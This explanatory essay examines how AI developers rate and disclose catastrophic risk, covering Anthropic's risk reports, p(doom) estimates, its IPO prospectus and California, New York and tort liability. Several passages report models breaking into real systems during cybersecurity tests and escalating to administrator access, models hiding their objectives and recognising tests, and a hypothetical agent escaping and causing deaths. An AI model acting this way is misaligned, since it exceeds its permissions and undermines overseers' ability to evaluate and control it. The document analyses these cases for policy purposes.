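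This looks like the method engineers use for aircraft, except that Anthropic mostly puts words rather than numbers into the formula. It considers severe misalignment across many situations "very unlikely" and thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the remaining chance of catastrophe is 1% × 0.4, or 0.4%. If they mean 10% and 50%, it is 5%, more than twelve times as high. Both readings are reasonable, so the formula does little to narrow the estimate.

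Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doesn't see how anyone could use it. He also examines the claim that the models have little ability to act covertly. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. It supports the claim partly with tests in which models did badly at concealing their reasoning and actions, but a model that was good at concealment might recognise a test and hide the skill.

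Anthropic also relies on noticing when something goes wrong, and Mowshowitz objects that it recently failed to. By his account, models in one set of cybersecurity tests had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic found out only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. He still agrees that "low" is about right for the misalignment risk from current models, and would have chosen it over "very low" even if he had accepted every step of Anthropic's argument.

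The February rating for known chemical and biological weapons had a similar weakness. It depended partly on filters that Anthropic was confident in but had unknowingly left off in contractors' exchanges. The gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the actual danger may have been slight.

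In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", based mainly on a survey of 16 staff about how they used Opus 4.6, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR found faults in the survey's design and also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

With only 16 people surveyed, one answer can noticeably change the result. Even if all of them had answered "no" to a question, and Anthropic had picked them at random, up to about 17% of its staff might still have answered "yes" (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The survey also measured opinions about a model's usefulness, not the probability of a catastrophe.

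METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of other evidence that had emerged since Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so.

So Anthropic was probably right, but had not shown why. Part of METR's evidence also existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. A lack of bad news after a release can help confirm a rating, but it comes too late to help a company decide whether to release the model.

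METR's independence is useful here, but it depends on access that Anthropic chooses to give. Mowshowitz noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish instead

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly rate what a model can do, rather than how likely a catastrophe is. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra described the model's abilities, and the company did not place the risk remaining after safeguards on any scale. Its original framework had rated that risk from low to critical, but OpenAI dropped this rating in 2025. In its reports on Gemini models, Google DeepMind similarly states whether a model has reached a critical capability level.

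Outsiders can check a capability level more easily than a risk rating, because they can run their own tests. But a capability level leaves out how much danger remains. Anthropic's "low" is vague, but it does describe the remaining danger, so critics have been able to dispute it.

METR has tried to compare companies directly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents that a company uses internally operate outside its control. Because an outside body applied one method to all four companies, the comparison is fairer than one based on each company's own wording, though it covers only one route to catastrophe.

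### Whether a 10% chance and a "low" risk contradict each other

Hubinger gave both assessments in the same post and evidently sees no contradiction between them. After putting the chance of extinction at more than 10%, he wrote that "the risk from present models is low" and referred readers to Anthropic's latest risk report. He was worried instead about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. In October 2025 he had also internally reviewed the pilot report in which Bowman and colleagues called the risk from deployed models very low.

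As with Amodei's 25%, Hubinger's figure and the August rating don't strictly contradict each other. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, all developers and systems that don't exist yet. The August rating covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. It includes harm those models might do later by corrupting their successors, but not the dangers that more capable successors would pose by themselves. Even the "absolute" rating leaves out more careless developers, whom Hubinger's figure includes.

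The risks of separate releases also add up when each is much smaller than the 2% in Häggström's example. If each new model carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, which many people might call low, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 30 independent releases is 1 − 0.995^30, or about 14%. Five developers that each released two models a year would reach 30 releases in three years.

Conversely, a total risk of 10% over 30 independent releases means about 0.35% per release, and a total of 25% means about 0.95%, or roughly 1 in 105. Anthropic hasn't said what "low" means, so readers can't tell whether it would call a 1-in-105 chance of catastrophe "low".

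The releases probably aren't independent, however. Developers reuse training methods and safeguards, so one hidden flaw could affect every model. Suppose there is a 5% chance that today's methods have such a flaw, and that each release has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if they do and no chance otherwise. Before the first release, an outsider would still put the risk of any one release at 0.5%. But the total risk over 30 releases is only about 4.8%, because there is a 95% chance that the methods have no such flaw.

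Dependence lowers the total in that example. A rising risk has the opposite effect, since later models are more capable.

| Assumption about 30 releases | Risk of the first release | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk each time, independent | 0.5% | 14% |
| 5% chance of a shared flaw that makes each release 10% risky | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Risk grows by a tenth with each release, independent | 0.1% | 15% |

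If the risk grows with each release, the first release has one-fifth of the risk it has in the simple case, but the total risk is slightly higher. The thirtieth release alone has a risk of about 1.6%. The 14% is an illustration rather than a forecast, because developers could prevent this growth if their safeguards improved as quickly as their models, and they may also stop after a near miss.

Hubinger's worry is closer to the growing risk than to the constant one. If most of the danger comes from self-improving AI, Anthropic could correctly rate one model after another "low" and still be heading for the outcome he fears, so the ratings are weak evidence about whether the overall course is safe. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic add projections for future models to its risk reports, although he accepts that the reports are already very long. Projections would be less certain than ratings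 of current models, but they would address the risk that Anthropic's staff find most frightening.

### How differently people read "very low"

Even if a company knows exactly what it means by "very low", readers may understand it differently. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, discovered this in 1951 after his office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When he asked colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

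The best-known research concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and say what probabilities the terms conveyed. Their answers varied widely, partly in line with their views on climate change. They also tended to choose figures closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than it was meant to convey.

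Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson found the same tendency in 2014, in 25 samples of people from 24 countries speaking 17 languages. When they printed the numerical range next to the term in each sentence, people's interpretations came closer to the official definitions.

Patients make even larger errors about the side effects of medicines. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) told people taking statins about two possible side effects, using either words or numbers. One was pancreatitis, which affects 0.04% of patients. Both groups greatly overestimated their chance of getting it, but the average estimate was 18% among people who read that it was "rare" and 2.1% among people who saw the number.

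These findings suggest that some readers take "very low" to mean a higher risk than Anthropic intends, so vague wording does not necessarily reassure people. However, the studies tested words for probability, and "risk" also involves severity. A reader might take a "low risk" of catastrophe to mean a small chance, a small disaster, or both.

Official scales can give similar phrases for low probabilities very different meanings. Under the IPCC's definitions, a 9% chance of human extinction would be "very unlikely", and Amodei's 25% would be "unlikely". European rules for medicine leaflets reserve "very rare" for side effects that occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients. The upper limits of "very unlikely" and "very rare" therefore differ by a factor of 1,000. Anthropic could clarify its own ratings in one line by giving a probability range and a time period for each term.

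### Whether companies should publish soft percentages

Every p(doom) is a soft percentage, meaning that it rests mainly on judgement. Hassabis's objection to giving one is good, because people tend to treat a number as a measurement. There is no data on how often civilisations survive inventing superintelligence, and an extinction forecast can't be scored in the usual way. If humanity is still here in 2036, that won't refute Hubinger's estimate, because he thought survival was the more likely outcome.

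People at an AI laboratory may say 10% to express great uncertainty about something without precedent, as Axios explains, but people outside hear a safety alarm. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company doesn't yet know how to make it safe. Those passengers would have good reason to be alarmed, and if Hubinger means what he wrote, the public hasn't misunderstood him by being alarmed too.

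Cal Newport, a computer scientist, objects more harshly in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*. He calls the rhetoric "deranged" and complains that Anthropic's engineers have no interest in stopping. He wants people to be specific about what "AI" means in such warnings, which in his view is an ordinary program that repeatedly sends a language model a description of its goal and current state.

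Newport is right that a percentage without a mechanism is hard to evaluate. His complaint about stopping is less fair to Anthropic's leadership. Amodei said "We need to slow down" within a week of Hubinger's post, as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported, although he wanted other companies to slow down too. Newport's description of the technology also doesn't settle how dangerous it is, because a simple program that repeatedly calls a very capable model could still do a great deal of harm.

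The main argument for publishing numbers is that vague words hide disagreement and change. If Anthropic had published estimates of, say, 0.1% for Opus 4.6 and 0.4% for Mythos Preview instead of describing both risks as "very low", the public would have known that the estimated risk had quadrupled and could have asked why that was acceptable. Numbers also let people add up the risk from many models and compare the total with risk limits in other industries. If the people building AI privately believe there is a one-in-ten chance of extinction, everyone else has a strong interest in knowing that, even if the estimate is rough.

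The objections apply most strongly to a number given without explanation on stage or in a short post, and less to a range in a written report that defines the event and the period, states its assumptions and describes how widely the company's own experts disagree. Such a range would still be a judgement, but a company that decides to release a model has already made that judgement, and leaving out the number only makes the decision harder to question.

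Companies could also forecast smaller events that people can check within months. For example, Anthropic could have estimated in February how often its models would break into real systems during tests. Outsiders could then have compared that estimate with the incidents it had disclosed by August, which would have given them some evidence of how far to trust its judgement on the larger risks.

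## How catastrophe is described to investors

Anthropic's prospectus describes catastrophe without a rating or a percentage. In the United States, a company planning its first public sale of shares files a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), on Form S-1, to tell investors about its business and finances. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft. It published the prospectus on 26 October, 24 days before its listing.

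### What a risk factor is for

Under an SEC rule, Item 105, a company must discuss the material factors that make its shares a speculative or risky investment and explain how each one affects the company or the shares.

Anthropic warns that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" and adds that this could adversely affect its business, Associated Press reported. Harm to the business seems a minor worry if nobody can make the technology safe, but Anthropic mentions it because companies have to explain such harm in a risk factor.

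Information is "material" if a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court said that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and its size. At Anthropic's initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, even a 1% chance of losing everything would be an expected loss of $15 billion. The company could hardly have left out a risk that large, particularly one its chief executive discusses in public.

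Lawyers write risk factors with "could" and "may" because they are describing things that might happen. The warnings also protect the company, since an investor who read about a danger before buying will struggle to claim later that the company hid it. SEC staff often object when a company softens a risk factor by describing how it reduces the danger. A risk factor can therefore include little about the safeguards that take up much of a risk report, so it is likely to sound more alarming than the report even when the facts are the same.

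### The law behind the wording

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated a material fact or left out one that the company had to include or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The company's directors, the officers who signed the statement and the banks that underwrote the offering are also liable unless they can show that they took reasonable care.

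Filing a prospectus changes the consequences for a company of talking about catastrophe. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, the website The State of AI described existential risk as an "unusually cheap" subject for the company, one that had helped distinguish its products. In the prospectus, Anthropic's officers and directors had to sign their names to what they wrote about that risk.

Under a 1995 law, investors generally can't sue a listed company over a forward-looking statement if the company identified it as one and attached meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this "safe harbour", so Anthropic can't use it to defend the forecasts in its prospectus. One of those forecasts, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), is that well-managed AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach.

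Anthropic can use an older doctrine developed by judges, called "bespeaks caution", under which sufficiently specific warnings can stop an optimistic prediction from being misleading. Vague warnings are much less useful. A company selling shares for the first time therefore has good reason to make its risk factors long, detailed and gloomy.

A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 1996, a federal judge in New York compared this to warning a fellow hiker about a possible ditch when you know the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

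Two later cases involved technology companies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in 2018 that its risk factors had not materially changed, even though it had found a flaw that exposed users' private data. Facebook warned that improper access to user data could harm its business, although it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused such data. A federal appeals court in California let investors sue Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without ruling on the dispute.

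Not all courts are as strict. In a 2015 case against Yum! Brands, which owns KFC, another appeals court thought reasonable investors were unlikely to infer anything about a company's present state from a warning about future harm. The lawsuits against Alphabet and Facebook relied on an anti-fraud rule that requires investors to show that a company acted knowingly or recklessly. Section 11 doesn't require investors to prove this against the company, so a misleading "could" carries more legal risk in a first offering than in a later report.

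### What Anthropic warned investors about

Anthropic's most quoted warning comes from one sentence, which ABC News printed in full. In it, Anthropic writes that people "within our organization" and outside it have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and run it without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. The company sees particular danger if people misuse, replicate or weaponise the systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

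If we read that sentence literally, Anthropic asserts only that people have these concerns and doesn't say whether its directors share them. Summaries can omit this detail. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), for example, attributes to the filing the stronger claim that advanced AI systems "pose existential risks".

The sentence is close to the controllable-risk framing because it presents the danger as depending on a lack of appropriate safeguards. But Anthropic also concedes that its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The two passages are more worrying together, though the first is about future systems and the second is mainly about current ones.

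After the Facebook case, a careful lawyer would add the words "have been". Anthropic treats several other dangers the same way. It says its most capable models have already shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, it also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight.

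Anthropic also warns that it may not be able to tell how safe its models are. In an earlier version of the prospectus, which Reuters reviewed in September, Anthropic called models' possible awareness of its tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. In the October version, it says that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline as a result. Models also write a growing share of Anthropic's code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it.

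These warnings make the August risk report's "low" rating for misalignment harder to rely on, because Anthropic based that rating partly on its models' limited ability to act covertly and now tells investors that this ability is growing. The warnings don't contradict the rating, since a model can get better at concealment and still be bad at it. In these warnings, Anthropic doesn't say how much the risk has risen.

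Anthropic also acknowledges a possible conflict between capability and safety. It says that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. In the September version, it said that safety work is resource-intensive, has unclear returns, and competes for money with computing power and staff. It didn't disclose how much it spends on safety, but had separately said that safety work received about 6% of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July.

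Anthropic also doubts that it could buy enough insurance. Nolan quotes its warning that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, could cover. For investors, this means a large claim could ruin the company. It also matters to everyone else, because a bankrupt company can't compensate many victims, and an insurer that won't cover a danger has no reason to inspect the company's precautions against it.

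### Who acts, who loses and whether there is a choice

The five questions that separate the controllable-risk framing from the gamble framing give an unusual result for these warnings.

The passages about catastrophe that reporters quoted contain no probabilities. Nolan mentions Amodei's estimate of 10–25% as background, not as part of the filing. Item 105 doesn't require a number, and lawyers have little reason to volunteer one that investors might later use in court.

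An investor might argue that "could" is misleading when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of things going very badly at one in four. The Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015) gives this argument some support. The Court said that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. Anthropic could reply that Amodei's estimates were already well known and that it had disclosed that its own people were concerned. That is probably a good defence, but it depends on investors having learned the number elsewhere.

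Anthropic's account of who controls the odds is mixed. Safeguards matter in the main sentence, but many of the others describe the actions of the models or "bad actors". Anthropic often describes itself as suffering the consequences. For instance, it warns that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business. There are exceptions, such as the statement in the September version that "our development of highly advanced models" could further increase the risk of harm.

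Anthropic's prospectus describes the loss from a catastrophe as falling on humanity in one sentence and on the company's business in most of the others. A risk factor cannot easily convey how these losses differ for an investor. Suppose an investor believes there is a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years and is choosing between $100 of Anthropic shares and $100 of government bonds. Extinction, the worst danger in the prospectus, would make both worthless, so the risk of it gives the investor no reason to prefer the bonds. The risk of a cyberattack that bankrupted only Anthropic would be a reason to prefer them.

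Under Section 11, investors can recover at most the offering price of their shares, so the limit for the whole offering is roughly the $81 billion that Anthropic raised. They must sue within three years of the offering, while Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction covers ten years. People who never bought shares can't sue under Section 11, even if AI harms them.

Anthropic doesn't have to explain in a risk factor why the danger is acceptable, or when the company would stop. Semafor's satirical column *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) imagines what such a disclosure might look like. In it, management considers the collapse of civilisation "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission". This is the full gamble framing, because management decides to accept the danger and gives a reason. The real warnings describe the danger without saying that anyone has decided to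 accept it.

The founders give some of the company's reasons in a letter to investors elsewhere in the prospectus, where they write that they started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. But the business discussion can make going ahead sound necessary. Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier. Staying at the frontier is a choice, as the company admits in Claude's constitution when it calls its strategy a calculated bet.

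In these warnings, companies list ways the business could suffer, and investors must draw their own conclusions. The companies don't claim that the risk is at an acceptable level or argue that it is worth taking, so the warnings don't fit either framing well.

### Whether the prospectus is candid

Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning" about building a business around technology that may become harder to control. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes nearly the opposite in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and plays the danger down "quite a lot". He thinks the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

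Mills and Mowshowitz disagree partly because they compare the prospectus with different things. Mills compares it with those of other companies going public, and says Anthropic is the first in modern history to include such existential warnings. Mowshowitz writes for readers who already know Anthropic, and the prospectus is mild compared with what the company's leaders say elsewhere. Hubinger had written that he and others "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The prospectus describes this as a concern that unnamed people had raised.

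Mowshowitz is right about the key sentence. It is 61 words long, less than a thousandth of the risk section, and describes a belief without identifying who holds it. His criticism applies less well to the disclosures about break-ins and circumvented safeguards, which are specific and embarrassing. But even these are weaker evidence of candour than they seem, because Anthropic had strong legal reasons to include them.

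He also says that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic may be telling the public that it would make such sacrifices while giving investors less reason to expect them. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but treats its other proposals for slowing AI development as useful only if the whole industry adopts them. Investors might well find that reassuring, but Hubinger's fear is about self-improving AI.

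### SpaceX, OpenAI and the length of the warnings

Reporters made much of the length of Anthropic's risk section. Associated Press and The Straits Times counted pages, while Axios counted words.

| Filing | Pages of risk factors | Words of risk factors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September version | About 80 of 261 | – |
| Anthropic, October version | 93 of 335 | 69,800 |
| SpaceX | About 38 of 277 | – |
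| Quantinuum, a quantum computing company | – | 50,400 |
| Meta | – | 15,600 |

Risk factors take up about 31% of the main body in Anthropic's September version and about 14% in SpaceX's filing. Anthropic also spent far more pages on risks than the 48 it spent describing its business. But length is a poor measure of how much a filing discusses catastrophe. Many of Anthropic's risk factors concern ordinary commercial matters such as computing contracts, dependence on a few large customers and opposition to data centres, and Quantinuum wrote more than 50,000 words about the risks of quantum computing.

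SpaceX now includes xAI, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10–20%. If Mills is right that no earlier filing went as far as Anthropic's, SpaceX gave investors a milder warning despite Musk's estimate. One reason may be that AI is only part of SpaceX's business. Another may be that Anthropic had published so much about catastrophe that leaving it out of the prospectus would have looked like concealment, while a company that has published less is under less pressure to include it.

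OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that the company submitted a confidential draft in June but had not decided when to list. In September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't rush to go public, according to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). By December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

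SEC policy requires OpenAI to publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. OpenAI's lawyers will have Anthropic's text to work from. They would probably find it hard to justify a much weaker warning than Anthropic's, since Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction and OpenAI has classified one of its models as Critical.

### The case for a disclosure to everyone else

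Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, thinks a prospectus addresses too few of the people at risk. He points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the modern prospectus grew out of the railway manias, when investors needed to know what could go wrong for them. Anthropic's prospectus includes catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents only as risks to the company itself. It also lists the company's openness about AI's dangers as a risk, because opponents could cite its statements in lawsuits against it.

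Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on how Anthropic's products could harm everyone else. In it, the company would explain, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He found that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once in the prospectus and never mentions the loss of human skills.

His evidence comes from a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who had the traumatic job of labelling toxic content. These are real harms, but they are not catastrophes, and Anthropic didn't cause all of them.

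Anthropic already publishes something close to what Chakravorti wants for catastrophic risk, because its risk reports cover danger to the world rather than to shareholders. However, Anthropic chooses the method and scale for those reports, and readers harmed by an error in one have no equivalent of Section 11. A public statement would add most if it gave the probability, event and period that the prospectus leaves out, and if someone outside the company could challenge it.

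Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects. It must also report periodically on how it has served those people, but Delaware requires it to send that report only to shareholders. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty.

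## What each framing lets others hold a company to

People who own no shares in an AI company have to rely on other kinds of law or on public pressure, and what the company has said about catastrophe matters for both.

Controllable-risk statements look more useful to outsiders who want to hold a company to its word. If a company promises not to release a model until certain safeguards work, outsiders can try to find out whether those safeguards worked. A company that calls its work a bet admits that it knows about the danger but promises very little.

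Nobody can check a company's claim that "risks are acceptably low" unless the company also states a limit or says what it will do to stay below one. An admission of danger can matter a great deal in court, because the penalty for causing harm often depends on what the company knew beforehand.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which a model does one of these things:

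- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes a fall in share value and harm that builds up over many small incidents. It specifies no probability, so a company and the state could disagree about whether a one-in-10,000 chance is "material".

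SB 53's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds and applies safeguards, but the law doesn't set the thresholds or define how much risk is too much. A company that promises more can therefore break the law in more ways. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

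It isn't obvious which promises are legally binding under SB 53. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, so it could argue that breaking its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would not break the law. But SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the state could argue that the policy meets that definition.

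SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The text doesn't limit this to formal documents, so a chief executive's interview might count. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Anthropic's February rating for known chemical and biological weapons relied partly on filters that, unknown to the company, were off for its contractors. Its good faith would probably not be in doubt, so the argument would be about whether it was reasonable to vouch for the filters without checking that they were on everywhere.

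Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, which go up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's stock-market listing raised about 81,000 times that maximum. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers only staff responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, and only when they go to the authorities or certain colleagues, not to journalists.

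Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state of California within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A committee analysis for the State Assembly lists this requirement of harm among the ways legislators narrowed the bill. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have qualified as a loss of control, since nobody is known to have been hurt. A model deceiving its developer outside a test can qualify even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

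A framework can be specific enough for outsiders to allege a violation without settling whether one occurred, as an early complaint against OpenAI shows. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the group said the company had not applied the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

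### New York and the Federal Trade Commission

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. As passed, it would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have limited risk itself, and a court could have applied the limit regardless of what the company had promised. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought most of the text close to California's.

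As amended, the act will apply from January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million. Without the ban, New York will also mostly hold companies to what they have written themselves.

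The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a special AI law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Neither step accuses the companies of wrongdoing.

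The FTC's powers over deceptive and unfair practices match the two framings quite well. A practice is deceptive if a company makes a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Deception is the natural charge against a company that exaggerates its safeguards. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. A company can be honest about a gamble and still fail that test. The FTC would have to weigh the benefits, though, and Anthropic says it has already done so and concluded that they outweigh the risk. For a first violation, the FTC usually obtains an order to change the practice rather than a fine.

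### A lawsuit built on executives' warnings

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to block the companies' development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

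Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with accounts of AI agents breaking into real systems. It then quotes Dario Amodei's 25% estimate, Elon Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon", Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Anthropic's warning to investors about the limits of insurance. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," the lawyers write. They argue that the companies know the danger and have no realistic plan to prevent it.

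In the complaint, the lawyers accuse all the companies of assigning "intolerably high odds" to disaster, but the only number in its opening pages is Amodei's. For Google, they quote a Google DeepMind paper that says advanced AI could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity", though the paper is mainly about how to prevent such harms. So a company's words can be used as an admission even when it presents the risk as controllable.

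The plaintiffs will find it harder to show that they can sue. Under this law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, and they haven't lost either to a catastrophe that hasn't happened. They may be able to count money they have spent responding to the companies' conduct as a loss. A judge may also be reluctant to halt much of an industry on the basis of interviews.

### Two companies that cause the same harm

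Suppose two companies each test an AI agent that escapes, disables hospital computers and causes 200 deaths. Both companies had the same evidence beforehand and took the same precautions, but one had written that its "risks are acceptably low", while the other had written "we think there is a 10% chance of disaster".

The victims' families could sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this. A company should take a precaution if it costs less than the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. American transport regulators valued preventing one death at $9.1 million in 2015, so 200 deaths would be a loss of $1.82 billion.

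At a 10% probability, the expected loss is $182 million. If spending $20 million on better monitoring would have prevented the accident, the company should have spent it. At 0.1%, the expected loss is $1.82 million, and the same monitoring looks excessive.

Courts consider what a reasonable developer would have done, so a company can't escape liability by sincerely believing a foolishly low estimate of the risk. Since the evidence and precautions were the same, both companies should in principle get the same verdict. But families suing the "10%" company can quote its estimate, while families suing the "acceptably low" company would need experts to show that the risk was higher. The second case would be easier if the company had also published a detailed framework and broken it, because juries can generally treat a company's own rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, though breaking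 one isn't automatically negligent.

Recklessness is worse than negligence because it means consciously disregarding a known risk, and it can lead to punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. In California, families would need clear and convincing evidence of something like a "willful and conscious disregard" for others' safety, and would have to connect it to a senior person at the company. A chief executive's published estimate proves knowledge of the risk but not disregard for it. Surgeons know that some patients will die, but they aren't reckless if they operate carefully.

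A company that called the risk "acceptably low" is safer in court only if it believed what it wrote. If its senior staff privately thought the chance of catastrophe was 10%, families suing it could use that statement as evidence of concealment, which would look worse to most jurors than an open admission of the risk.

A company can be held strictly liable for harm even if it wasn't careless. American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under a widely used summary of the law, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and must not be in common use. Training the most capable models isn't common, even though using AI is. A judge would still have to decide whether developing software can count as abnormally dangerous.

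| Legal route | "Risks are acceptably low" | "A 10% chance of disaster" |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Could be misleading if the company had no reasonable basis for it | Hard to attack as too reassuring |
| FTC | Possible deception | Possible unfairness |
| Negligence | Families must prove the risk was higher | Families can quote the company |
| Recklessness | Helps the company if sincere, hurts it badly if not | Proves knowledge but not disregard |
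| Strict liability | Supports the defence that care makes the activity safe | Supports the claim that care is not enough |

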